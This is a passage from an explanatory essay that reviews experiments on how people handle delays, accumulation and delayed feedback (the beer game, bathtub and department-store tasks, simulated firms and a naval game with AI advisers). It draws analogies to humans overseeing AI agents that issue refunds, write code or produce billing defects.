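The overseer of the refund agent overshot because her rule ignored the corrections she had already made. That rule was an assumption, and real people might keep better track of their corrections. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with simulated factories, warehouses and forest fires. None of the experiments below involved an AI agent, so applying their results to overseers is again an inference.

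### The beer game

The best-known test is the beer distribution game, which MIT uses to teach management students how delays and feedback affect a business. Four players run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers order beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive, so a player waits about three weeks for a delivery, or longer if the supplier has run out.

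Each week, a player pays 50 cents for each case in stock and a dollar for each case owed to a customer. The team with the lowest total cost wins a small pot of money. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week until week 5, when they start ordering eight a week for the rest of the game.

Sterman collected 48 games over four years, played by people ranging from undergraduates to senior executives. Players kept their accounts by hand, and he discarded the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. The costliest games were slightly more likely to contain such errors, so the remaining teams were probably a little better than average. They still spent $2,028 on average, about ten times the $204 benchmark he calculated.

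| Player | Highest weekly order (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | $380 | $54 |

Retailers ran short first, followed by the players further up the supply chain. They ordered more as their shortages grew, and much of the beer arrived when they no longer needed it. The largest backlog averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. Stocks then peaked at an average of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30. The swings also grew with each link up the chain, a pattern known as amplification. Customers raised their weekly orders by 4 cases, but the factory's orders rose by 28 at their peak. Because customers changed their orders only once, the cycle must have come from the players' decisions.

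### How much of the supply line players counted

Sterman describes the players' decisions with a rule:

order = expected loss + *α* × (desired stock − stock − *β* × supply line), never below zero.

The expected loss is the number of cases the player expects to ship out, so ordering that many keeps the stock steady. The bracket is the shortfall the player still sees, and *α* is the fraction of it that the player orders each week. The supply line is the beer already on order, and *β* is the share of it that the player takes into account. A player with *β* = 1 subtracts everything on order, while one with *β* = 0 ignores that beer until it arrives. The desired stock in this formula includes an allowance for the beer that should normally be on order. The order can't fall below zero because players can't send beer back.

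The refund overseer's original rule corresponds to *β* = 0, and keeping a full record of her changes would have raised it to 1.

Sterman fitted the weights to each player's orders separately. On average, the rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders. The average weights were 0.26 for *α* and 0.34 for *β*, and only five players counted more than two-thirds of the supply line. Costs are lowest when both weights are 1, because a player who counts everything on order can safely correct the whole remaining shortfall at once.

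At one factory, the player corrected 65 percent of the shortfall each week and ignored the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases a week to 20, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. At another factory, the player corrected 35 percent and counted the whole supply line. The distributor's orders rose further there, to 50 cases, but the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's did.

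Players also changed their orders erratically from week to week, but this added little to their costs. When Sterman replaced each player with a rule fitted to that player's orders, which kept the same weights but removed the erratic changes, costs fell by only about 5 percent.

A low *β* doesn't necessarily mean that a player forgot about an order, since a player whose supplier often runs out might reasonably put less weight on beer that could arrive late. But distrust of a supplier can't explain why factory players counted so little of their supply line, because the factory brews its own beer and always receives it on time. Averaging Sterman's estimates by role gives a *β* of about 0.25 for the factory players and between 0.35 and 0.4 for the others, though ten usable factory estimates are too few to establish a difference between the roles.

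### A gap of 100

Suppose a player is 100 cases short, orders half the remaining gap each week, and waits four weeks for each delivery. For simplicity, nobody buys beer in the meantime, so the expected loss is zero.

If she ignores the supply line, she still sees a gap of 100 every week, so she orders 50 cases four times, or 200 in total, before anything arrives. If she counts it fully, she orders 50, then 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, or about 94 in total. The middle column of the table uses the average weight from the beer game.

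| Total ordered by | *β* = 0 | *β* = 0.34 | *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Week 2 | 100 | 92 | 75 |
| Week 3 | 150 | 126 | 88 |
| Week 4 | 200 | 155 | 94 |
| Week 5 | 225 | 162 | 97 |
| Week 9 | 225 | 162 | 100 |

The first delivery arrives just before the player places her order in week 5. With *β* = 0, she is still 50 cases short at that point, so she orders another 25 and ends up with 125 too many. With the average weight, she ends up with 62 too many.

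By analogy, suppose an overseer's refund agent is 100 points too lenient. Each week she tightens its instructions by half the error in the latest reports, but a change takes four weeks to show up in them. Before she sees the effect of her first change, she has tightened the instructions by 200 points, twice the correction needed, and the agent will start refusing customers who deserve refunds.

The analogy is loose in some respects. Instructions to an agent can overlap or conflict, so their effects may not add up the way cases of beer do. The overseer could also test an instruction on old refund requests before using it, which a player can't do with an order. Sterman's weights describe people ordering beer, and people correcting an agent might keep better or worse track of what they have already changed.

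Sterman finds it implausible that managers in real firms forget what they have on order. He suggests that the problem arises instead in markets where many firms order at once without knowing what the others have ordered. Several people correcting the same agent could have a similar problem. Each might remember her own instructions but not know that two colleagues had responded to the same complaint.

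### One player with full information

The beer players' poor results might be partly due to limited information. They could see one another's stocks on the board, but three of the four didn't know what customers were ordering. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman gave players more information. The 49 participants, who included students, economists and company presidents, each managed the part of a simulated economy that produces machinery and other capital goods. Every two simulated years, they decided how much new production capacity to order, and it arrived after a construction delay. The screen showed every variable, and players could review the whole history and take as long as they liked. They did not know what the consumer goods industry would order next, but those orders rose only once, from 450 to 500 units, and then stayed constant.

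The score was the average gap between capacity and the production required, so lower scores were better. The average score was 591, or 31 times the optimum of 19. Excluding one player who scored more than 8,000, the average was 432, about 23 times the optimum. The best player scored 78. Optimal decisions would have restored balance within five periods of the change, but only four of the 49 players had restored it by the end of the 36-period game.

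For 27 players, the estimated weight on the supply line was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sterman concludes that most players ignored the supply line entirely, which goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a player who paid it some attention could also produce an imprecise estimate. A comparison among the players is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on how the optimum is calculated. Players who corrected shortfalls more forcefully tended to score worse, and those who gave the supply line more weight tended to score better.

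Besides the delay, players had to deal with feedback. Producing capital goods takes machinery, so each order for new capacity added to the demand that the player was trying to meet. When Sterman simulated the system using the players' average weights, it went through large cycles with this feedback but settled quickly, without oscillating, when the feedback was removed. The experiment is therefore evidence about delay combined with feedback, and it can't show how much harm delay would do alone. An overseer might face a similar combination if work she sends back for correction rejoins the queue she is trying to clear.

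### Late reports from a fire

Information can also arrive late, as it did for the refund overseer. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied this with a simulated forest fire. Participants acted as fire chief and decided where to send crews, while the fire kept spreading as the crews got ready, travelled and worked. *10 years on average doesn't mean 10 years in any case* (Größler, Bleijenbergh and Vennix, 2011) summarises four of these experiments, which Brehmer reported in 1995. He varied how quickly the crews reacted, how quickly the fire responded to their work, and how quickly reports of their progress reached headquarters. Participants did not adjust their decisions to the delays, even when he had explicitly told them that there were some.

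A fire chief who receives late reports needs to estimate how far the fire has spread since they were made. If the fire doubles in size every hour and the reports are an hour old, a chief who sends enough crews for the reported size sends half as many as the fire now needs. Ignoring the delay makes the chief's response too weak, but it makes players in the beer game order too much, because the beer that will fill their shortage is already on its way.

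An overseer who relies on yesterday's log could correct her agents too little or too much. If one agent has since passed a false belief to several others, the problem is now larger than it appears in the log, and her correction may be too narrow. If she has already tightened the instructions, the problem is now smaller than it appears, and another correction may be too strong. Telling her always to react more strongly, or always more gently, would therefore be poor advice.

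### When longer delays made no difference

Longer delays do not consistently worsen people's performance in experiments, as they should if people neglect delays. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had players set production to keep an inventory close to zero without changing production too often. Production affected the inventory immediately, and it also raised or lowered sales after a delay of zero, two or four periods. Diehl varied the strength and delay of this side effect and told players both settings before each game.

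He scored each game by dividing the lowest achievable cost by the player's cost, so a perfect score was 1. Across the games with a side effect, his published results average 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a two-period delay and 0.53 with a four-period delay. The strength of the side effect mattered much more than the delay. Scores averaged 0.70 with no side effect, 0.61 with a moderate one and 0.48 with a strong one.

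This doesn't show that delay is harmless. The main action took effect immediately in every game, so players never had to track production they had ordered but not yet received. They also knew how long the delay was, which an overseer often doesn't. And Diehl's analysis covered only nine people, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, tested the question again with another inventory task. The experiment varied delay and feedback strength together in a three-by-five design, according to *Analysis of the effects of different complexity factors on the complexity* (Özgün and Barlas, 2011). Größler and colleagues describe the results of this study and Diehl's 1989 study as partly mixed, but indicating worse performance with longer delays. The 1989 study found no such effect, so support for that reading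 has to come from the 1995 experiment.

In Özgün and Barlas (2012), *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, eight engineering students managed a stock of T-shirts with a delay of 2 to 11 days between their main decision and its result. They knew there was a delay but not how long it was. A typical player with too much stock cut production to the minimum, saw no response, and kept production there until the stock had fallen well below the target. The students did much worse with delays than in a final game without one. It is less certain that they did worse than in their first game without a delay, when they were still new to the task.

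Even here, the length of the delay had no clear effect on its own. Longer delays worsened performance mainly when the full response arrived at once or nearly so, and less when it built up gradually. Side effects or irregular responses did not significantly worsen the scores of other players, who faced them without a delay. This is almost the reverse of Diehl's result, probably in part because his players had immediate control of their stock and the T-shirt players did not.

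### Compared with what?

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure performance, because a total cost includes the unavoidable loss from the delay as well as the loss from the player's mistakes. In *Decision Making Tests with Different Variations of the Stock Management Game*, Aybat, Daysal and colleagues measured total fluctuations in stock, with ten players in each version of their game. In the simplest version, fluctuations averaged 365 without a delay and 443 with one. In a harder version, where players could change production only by changing capacity, the averages were 625 and 1,541, although one player accounted for about a third of the fluctuations in the delayed game. The effect of delay was statistically significant. But no player could have prevented stock from falling between an unexpected rise in sales and the first extra delivery, so part of the increase isn't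 due to bad decisions.

For the T-shirt game, Özgün and Barlas subtracted the smallest deviation a player could have achieved. In their earlier growth game, where players set the price and advertising for a lotion, they measured profit relative to a benchmark. Players of the growth game scored lower with delays than without them, but among the games with delays, they scored higher when the delays were longer.

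Subtracting the unavoidable loss from an overseer's total loss can lead to the opposite conclusion from dividing the total by it. In the refund example, the unavoidable loss was 1,000 with a 10-day lag and would be 2,000 with a 20-day lag. Suppose an overseer loses 2,000 with the shorter lag and 3,500 with the longer one. Her avoidable loss rises from 1,000 to 1,500, so by subtraction she has done worse. But her total falls from 2 times the unavoidable loss to 1.75 times, so by division she has done better. A company should use the total loss to decide whether to pay for faster audits, and the avoidable loss to estimate how much it could save through better decisions.

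The benchmark for the beer game has its own problems. Sterman couldn't calculate a true optimum, so he searched for the settings of his ordering rule that gave the lowest cost. The simulated players had no more information than the real ones, but he chose their settings by testing them against the actual pattern of demand. The best settings included a sales forecast that stays at four cases a week even after customers start ordering eight. That forecast keeps costs low in this game, but no player could have known that in advance. All four simulated players also follow the same sensible rule, while a real player has to cope with three others who may be panicking.

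On the other hand, the search covered only one kind of rule and gave all four players nearly the same settings, so an even lower cost may be possible. The tenfold gap is a better measure of how badly the teams did against a well-tuned team than of any one player's skill. The evidence that people neglect the supply line is stronger than that ratio because it comes from their orders rather than their costs.

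### Averages mistaken for deadlines

People can also allow for a delay but misunderstand its form. A fixed delay always lasts the same time, so everything that starts together finishes together. In a gradual or continuous delay, some effects come early and others late, and the stated length is only an average. The inventory experiments that Größler and colleagues review suggest that fixed delays cause larger swings, while gradual ones smooth people's reactions.

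Größler and colleagues tested whether people distinguish a fixed delay from one that varies around an average. They asked 71 students to advise a university where women held 33 of 300 professorships. The students chose what percentage of new professors should be women and estimated how long the university would take to have equal numbers of women and men. Half of them read that every professor stayed for exactly ten years, and the other half read that professors stayed for ten years on average.

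If half of all new professors are women, the university reaches equality after ten years in the fixed case, when it has replaced everyone. In the other case, a tenth of all professors leave each year, however long they have been there, so some of the original professors stay much longer. Women then hold about 36 percent of the posts after ten years, and the university takes about 45 years to come within two posts of equality.

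The two groups nevertheless gave similar answers, averaging 9.2 years in the fixed case and 10.8 in the gradual one. Among students whose hiring plans could reach the target, those in the fixed case overestimated the time by about one year, while those in the gradual case underestimated it by almost 22. The students knew the average stay but not how widely stays varied, so the size of that error depends on the spread the researchers assumed. With a narrower spread, the average underestimate was about 8 years, and with a very narrow one the two groups' errors no longer differed significantly. Still, the students seem to have treated the average stay as the length of every stay. Größler and colleagues report the same mistake at a service company, where managers knew that new staff needed 51 months on average to become fully productive and planned as if everyone would take exactly that long.

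The billing agent shows why this could matter to an overseer. If it still makes 3 defects a day, but the lag averages 30 days and every latent defect is equally likely to surface on any given day, some failures appear in the first week, so she gets an earlier warning. If she waits until the end of day 30 to introduce a rule that prevents all new defects, about 57 existing defects are latent at that point. About 21 are still latent at the end of day 60, causing roughly five failures a week. With a fixed lag, every defect would have surfaced by then. An overseer who had read "30 days on average" as "within 30 days" would probably conclude that her rule wasn't working.

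## Why do people misjudge what is building up?

The beer players lost track of orders that had not arrived yet. People also misjudge what is building up when nothing is in transit and they can see everything that enters and leaves. This is called stock-flow failure, the inability to infer from inflow and outflow how a stock changes. Researchers study it with simple tasks that have no delays or feedback. These tasks involve water, shoppers or money rather than AI agents.

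### A bathtub and a shop

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, asked students at MIT's business school to graph the amount of water in a bathtub over time. The tub starts with 100 litres and drains at a constant 50 litres a minute. The tap alternates between four minutes at 75 litres a minute and four minutes at 25. For the first four minutes the tub gains 25 litres a minute, reaching 200 litres. It then loses 25 litres a minute and is back at 100 by minute 8.

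In a harder version, the tap's flow falls steadily from 100 litres a minute to zero over four minutes and then climbs back. The water still rises for the first two minutes because more flows in than drains out. It peaks at 150 litres, when the inflow has dropped to 50 litres a minute, the same rate as the drain.

The researchers scored each drawing against a list of criteria, such as whether the stock rises whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow. The 182 students who did the easier version met 77 percent of the criteria on average, and the 150 who did the harder one met 48 percent. These scores give partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the 36 percent of students whom Sterman counted as drawing the water level correctly. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote down the right equations and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

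The department-store task replaces the water with people. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, used these numbers in one version:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

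When did the most people enter, and when did the most people leave? When was the shop fullest, and when was it emptiest?

The table shows directly that the most people entered in minute 4 and the most left in minute 11. To find when the shop was fullest and emptiest, a reader has to subtract the people leaving from the people entering each minute and keep a running total.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
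|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | +1 | +5 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −5 | −4 |
| Since the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

The shop is fullest in minutes 6 and 7 and emptiest in minute 12. Comparing the number of people entering and leaving is also a quicker way to find this. The number inside rises as long as more people enter than leave, so it peaks when the two flows are equal, in minute 7. After that it only falls, so the shop must be emptiest at either the start or the end. It is emptiest at the end because it gains only 12 people up to minute 7 and loses 24 afterwards.

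A group of 173 graduate students saw a graph of people entering and leaving a shop over 30 minutes. About 95 percent correctly identified when the most people entered and left, but only 44 percent could say when the shop was fullest and 31 percent when it was emptiest. Cronin and colleagues later showed 78 MIT students the numbers in a table and accepted any answer within a minute of the right one. Of these students, 54 percent found when the shop was fullest and 45 percent when it was emptiest.

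### Changes that didn't remove the error

Giving students 12 minutes of data instead of 30 did not clearly help them. When Cronin and colleagues drew the shorter version as a line graph, 52 percent found the fullest minute, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Students given a written description did no better than those given the table. Those who saw a bar chart did best, at 69 percent, but this too could be chance. With about 60 students in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

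Familiar settings didn't clearly help either. The researchers gave 47 undergraduates the same graph as a story about a shop, a bathtub or the distance between two cars, and only 28 percent overall found when the stock was highest. Each group had 13 to 18 students, so only a very large benefit would have shown up. In *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, Cronin and Gonzalez (2007) compared the shop with a personal bank account among 81 students. They also told some students that researchers would inspect their answers and compare them with answers from other highly ranked universities. In every combination of setting and instructions, 29 to 43 percent answered the questions about the stock correctly.

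In another experiment, Cronin and colleagues gave 32 undergraduates a stronger incentive by letting them leave as soon as all their answers were right, or otherwise after an hour. On the first try, 16 percent found the fullest minute, compared with 19 percent of a group without the incentive. The experimenter then marked the wrong answers and sent the students back to try again. Only 4 of the remaining 27 found it on the second try, but 9 of the remaining 23 did on the third. By the sixth try, 81 percent had found it, and the rest never did. Feedback eventually helped, although some students may have found the answer by ruling out wrong ones rather than by understanding the problem. Many had been confident in their answers and didn't believe the experimenter who told them they were wrong.

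### Expecting a stock to follow its inflow

In the 30-minute version, 29 percent of students made the same mistake of thinking the shop was fullest when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. In the table above, that would be minute 2. The shop is filling fastest then, but it keeps filling for another four minutes.

Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people expect a stock to follow the same pattern as its inflow or net flow (inflow minus outflow). Someone who relies on it will think a stock falls when its inflow falls. The bathtub drawings fit this explanation. When the tap's flow jumped from one rate to another, 11 percent of students drew a water level that jumped too. When the flow changed smoothly, only 2 of 150 drew a jump.

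The heuristic sometimes gives the right answer. If the net flow into a stock grows exponentially, the stock eventually grows exponentially at the same rate. A company that has seen its defects and backlog rise together might therefore expect them to fall together, though they may not.

Cronin and colleagues tested the heuristic directly by giving each of 282 students one of eight pairs of flows and asking them to graph the number of people in the shop. 54 percent drew a curve of the right general shape. Among the wrong drawings, 71 percent matched the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

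In one of the eight pairs, arrivals fall steadily but stay above departures until the end, so the number of people in the shop keeps rising, but more slowly. Of the 35 students who saw this pair, 44 percent drew the wrong curve. Nearly half of those drew a straight line going up, and only a third drew a falling number of people. So about one student in seven thought the number of people was falling because arrivals were falling.

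Official statistics can contain similar mistakes. Booth Sweeney and Sterman describe US government survey figures in which the number of people who had ever used cocaine dropped sharply from the late 1980s. That number can fall only when users die. In 1993 the modeller Jack Homer showed that the drop was impossibly steep even if nobody had tried the drug for the first time in those years. The true number must have kept rising, though more slowly. The correlation heuristic is one possible reason officials missed the problem, but the case doesn't show whether it was the actual one.

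### Poor reasoning or misleading questions?

*On the importance of behavioral operational research* (Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, 2013) argues that the department-store task misleads people who understand accumulation well enough. Questions about the busiest minutes encourage them to look for every answer in the graph's peaks. A box marked "Can't be determined" suggests the problem may have no solution. The task also leaves out how many people were in the store at the start, so anyone who tries to count the people inside gets stuck.

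The researchers rewrote the task and tested it on 69 students at a Finnish technical university. The new version had smoother curves and no box, and it replaced the questions about the flows with one about when the number of people increased and decreased. Of the students who got the new version, 88 percent found the minute when the most people were present, compared with 41 percent of those who got the original. For the minute when the fewest were present, the figures were 72 and 24 percent.

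This is strong evidence that presentation matters, but the follow-up experiments were less consistent. In a group of 219 students, 58 percent succeeded with a version that kept the original jagged graph but dropped the box and the flow questions, against 57 percent with the original. Of 63 other students, 90 percent had succeeded with a nearly identical version, but Hämäläinen and colleagues had no control group in that experiment, so those students may just have been better at the task. In the last experiment, 44 percent succeeded with the original. Asking people to explain in writing how to use the graph raised this to 70 percent, and leaving out the question about the emptiest minute raised it to 69 percent, but making both changes raised it to only 55 percent.

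The new question in the most successful version also nearly gives away the answer, because the shop is fullest when the number of people stops increasing. The result suggests that many people can apply the rule when a question points them to it, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of the rule themselves.

People can misjudge what is building up even when asked about it directly. Cronin and colleagues showed 37 undergraduates a graph in which 10 people a minute enter an empty shop and 5 leave, and asked them to write down how many people were in the shop each minute. Eighteen got it wrong, mostly by writing 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

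The shape of the graph seems to matter less than the wording. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, tested 957 people online with 18 versions of the department-store graph. They varied where the two lines cross, which of the areas between them is larger, and by how much. Participants correctly judged which area was larger about 98 percent of the time. But only 18 percent identified the minute when the store was fullest, and 13 percent the minute when it was emptiest. None of the variations made a significant difference. All 18 versions came with the same four questions and the same box, so the experiment doesn't test the objection about wording, which Gonzalez and colleagues leave open.

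The correlation heuristic can explain only some of the errors in their results. About half of the wrong answers about which minute was fullest matched a peak in the inflow or net inflow. A third of the people who answered wrongly had ticked the box.

Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) found in *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning* that the subject of a problem can also affect how people answer it. They gave 202 psychology students one of three versions of a problem. In the basic version, 101 students saw a graph of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere levelling off and had to work out what future emissions would produce it. The correct answer is that emissions fall until they equal the amount that nature absorbs. A statistical model classified far more of these students' answers as rising than as falling. Neither direction was clearly more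 common among the 51 students who got the climate problem with debt as an analogy, or among the 50 who saw the same graph presented as a debt and had to plan spending.

That seems to contradict the experiments in which a bank account didn't help, but a falling line doesn't prove that students understood the problem. Kary and colleagues note that students may have just thought that debt is bad and spending should therefore fall. Also, most of the students compared were tested at different times, not randomly assigned to one problem or the other.

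There is good evidence that many people don't apply the rule for accumulation unprompted. Some probably don't know the rule, while others know it but don't think to use it. The studies give little support to the idea that people fail because they can't read the graphs. Wording can change the failure rate a great deal, but the Finnish experiments don't show which changes in wording matter.

### A dashboard that looks good

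Suppose an overseer's dashboard shows how many new defects her team finds each week in an agent's code. Over five weeks, the number falls from 10 to 6. There were 20 unfixed defects at the start, and engineers fix 4 a week throughout.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New defects | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Fixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Backlog at end of week | 26 | 31 | 35 | 38 | 40 |

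The chart shows fewer new defects every week while the backlog doubles. If the team keeps finding 6 a week, the backlog will keep growing by 2 a week. It will stop growing only when new defects fall to 4 a week, and it will shrink if they fall below that.

The evidence comes from students and online workers, so the claim that overseers would misread such a chart is an inference. Booth Sweeney and Sterman expect the error outside the laboratory too, partly because managers often see stocks and flows in graphs and spreadsheets much like the ones in these tasks. In the laboratory task closest to this case, though, only about one student in seven drew a falling stock. Those students saw both flows on one graph and had to think about the stock. An overseer who glances at a chart that shows only new defects has neither advantage, so she might do worse.

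She could also ask for the right thing without knowing how much of it she needs. As with the debt, she doesn't need to understand accumulation to see that defects are bad and that there should be fewer new ones. It is harder to see that 6 new defects a week is still too many.

If the engineers start fixing 6 defects a week, the backlog stops growing, but it stays at 40 until the team fixes more than it finds. Booth Sweeney and Sterman tested a similar point with a factory whose orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week. Production takes four weeks to respond, so inventory falls by 4,000 units, and production has to exceed orders for a while to rebuild it. Only 44 percent of 225 students drew production rising above orders, and 11 percent drew a surplus that matched the lost inventory.

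Plotting the backlog on the dashboard would save people from having to work it out, but the plot would include only the defects someone had found. In the billing software, both the backlog and the number of new defects found would have stayed at zero for the first 30 days, while 90 latent defects built up.

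## Can people tell which earlier action caused a late failure?

An overseer who knew that 90 latent defects had built up in the billing software would still have to find out which of the agent's changes had caused them. If she blames the wrong change, she may undo sound work and leave the fault in place. The same problem, known as credit assignment, arises in training algorithms. Most of the evidence on how people handle it comes from simulated firms, a real factory and simple laboratory tasks, though one recent experiment used AI advisers.

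### A naval game with two advisers

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) put people in command of an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. The players had to protect their own carrier while damaging the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to launch for defence and how many for attack. Each aircraft could fly only once, for at most two minutes, so launching it too early wasted it.

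Two AI systems advised the player. DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to launch in defence, and OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy carrier. DefenseAI tended to recommend launching several defenders as soon as enemy aircraft arrived, but players scored higher when they waited and launched them gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less, so a player who had just lost had the most to gain from changing the timing of the defence.

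The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games. Parakh and Feigh labeled the strategy in each game on a scale from risk-seeking (most aircraft attack) to loss-averse (most aircraft defend). Three balanced strategies in the middle of the scale differed in how soon and how gradually the player launched defenders, and a separate label covered erratic play. For balanced games, they also recorded whether the player attacked early or late. They then compared each game with the next. A game counted as bad if the final screen showed a score of zero, which is also how it displayed negative scores.

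After bad games, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late while keeping the same overall strategy, so they left the timing of their defence much as it was. Changes in attack timing depended on how the previous game had gone (χ² = 9.18, p = 0.002). Players also moved towards more defensive overall strategies after very bad games (scores of −4 or lower) than after very good ones (p = 0.043). With milder cut-offs of −1 and +1, there was no clear difference (p = 0.135).

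The result for attack timing is less solid than its p-value suggests. It comes from a model of how many transitions of each kind occurred. Converting the model's coefficients back into counts gives these figures:

| Attack in the previous game | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5.5 | 2 |
| Late | 1 | 5 |

If these are numbers of switches, late attackers switched almost as often after doing well as early attackers did after losing, which contradicts the conclusion that success made players stick to their strategy. If the counts include players who kept the same timing, they don't measure switching. In either case, a count can be high simply because many players started from that timing, and Parakh and Feigh report no adjustment for this. The standard errors also imply that the model uses only about 27 of the 130 transitions between consecutive games. The researchers'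 plots do show frequent shifts from early to late attack after bad results, so the tendency is probably real, but its strength is unclear.

### Other reasons to change the attack

Parakh and Feigh attribute the misdirected corrections to delayed feedback, but every player had the same delay. Without a comparison group that learned the effect of each decision immediately, nobody can separate the effect of the delay from the effects of time pressure, the competing demands of attack and defence, or the presence of two advisers. Players also got some feedback during the game. Both sides' scores stayed on the screen and players could see the health of every enemy aircraft, so an attentive player might have noticed when the defence was failing.

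The order of the games also complicates interpretation. Low scores were most common in the hardest games, and the game after a hard one was always easier. Some players may have changed their timing because they faced a weaker enemy.

Players also used the same five aircraft for attack and defence, so delaying the attack kept more aircraft available for defence. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players may have delayed for this reason. In that case, the players had blamed the right part of the game but chosen a weak remedy. After each game, players answered a questionnaire about whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but Parakh and Feigh have not analysed the answers. Their conclusions about whom players blamed therefore rest entirely on when and where the players launched aircraft.

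The experiment is fair evidence that people can respond to a loss by changing something that matters less, but weak evidence that delay is the reason. Someone overseeing one agent that writes code and another that tests it could make a similar mistake, tightening the tester's instructions after a failure caused by how the coding agent planned its changes.

### A quick return and a better one

An experiment with a simulated service firm comes closer to isolating the effect of delay, because the researchers randomly assigned people to short or long delays. In an early report, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, participants set the firm's pay and chose how to organise its work. Profits peaked under two strategies. The "Low Road" combined low pay with simple, standardised jobs and brought returns quickly. The "High Road" combined high pay with skilled teamwork and was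 50 percent more profitable in the long run, but the firm had to pay for training and better staff before it benefited.

The researchers recruited 859 people online, and 249 of them passed a strict screening test and completed the experiment attentively. Each managed the firm for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters and then chose a final strategy. Their payment depended on that strategy's long-term performance. People who had experienced long delays chose lower pay and simpler work, on average, and their strategies performed worse. The researchers also added random noise to some participants' results. Noise lowered performance less than half as much as the long delay did and made little further difference for people who already had long delays.

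All the factors in the analysis, including age, education and income, explained only 7 percent of the variation in performance, so delay shifted the average but did not determine what any one person chose. The shift may not be an error of reasoning. With a longer delay, less of the High Road's benefit appears within 24 quarters, so a participant who tries it has less evidence that it works. Rahmandad's simulated organisations also gave up slow strategies too early, although they had no human biases.

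In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2023) report two experiments that included experienced managers and general participants. Longer delays drew both groups towards strategies with quick returns. Delays and uncertainty also led people to stick with the strategies they initially favoured. The managers were more confident in their prior beliefs, so they did worse than the general participants when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected.

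Late outcomes could therefore lead an overseer to make opposite mistakes. She might give up too early on a useful policy, such as the test-writing day described earlier. Or she might keep a rule that worked well with human programmers but doesn't suit the agent, because the evidence against it takes too long to arrive.

### When pressure seems to work

Late feedback can also make a wrong explanation look more convincing each time people act on it. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes how this happens in factories and engineering departments. When output is too low, a manager has to decide whether the cause is the production process or the people. People's effort is the more obvious candidate because it comes just before the output, in the same place, and rises and falls with it. A worn machine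 or a bad procedure does its damage later and often somewhere else.

Suppose the manager blames the workers and demands more output. If they are already fully occupied, they can produce more only by skipping maintenance, training or repairs to the process. Output rises at once. The manager doesn't see what they skipped, and the workers are reluctant to mention it, so the rise looks like proof that they had been slacking. Months later, the neglected machines produce more defects and output falls. The manager doesn't connect this to the earlier pressure, concludes that the workers are slacking again, and pushes them harder. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error.

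One of the project managers interviewed had fallen behind schedule, and his boss made him phone in a status report every hour until the prototype met its specifications. The team soon solved the problem, which convinced the boss that he had been right to step in. But the team had already been working around the clock, and the calls took time away from solving it.

Cutting maintenance can look safe for a while, even to someone tracking it, because the sources of defects keep declining as long as workers remove them faster than new ones appear. Once deeper cuts let these sources accumulate, the extra defects take time to show up, and by then many other changes could explain them.

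The evidence comes from 64 interviews with 56 people about two improvement programmes at a US carmaker's electronics division, along with company records and observation. One programme tried to speed up product development and largely failed. Its leaders blamed undisciplined engineers, while the engineers said the new tasks had been added to all their old ones. The other programme cut the time needed to make a product from about 15 days to less than one day, and a supervisor said it succeeded because managers had stopped looking for someone to blame.

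This comparison fits the theory but doesn't test it, because Repenning and Sterman built the theory from these same two cases. Most of the interviews took place after the programmes had ended, when people already knew which one had succeeded. The programmes also differed in how soon people could see results. The pilot factory halved its production time within a year, whereas product development took so long that people judged the new process by anecdote and rumour.

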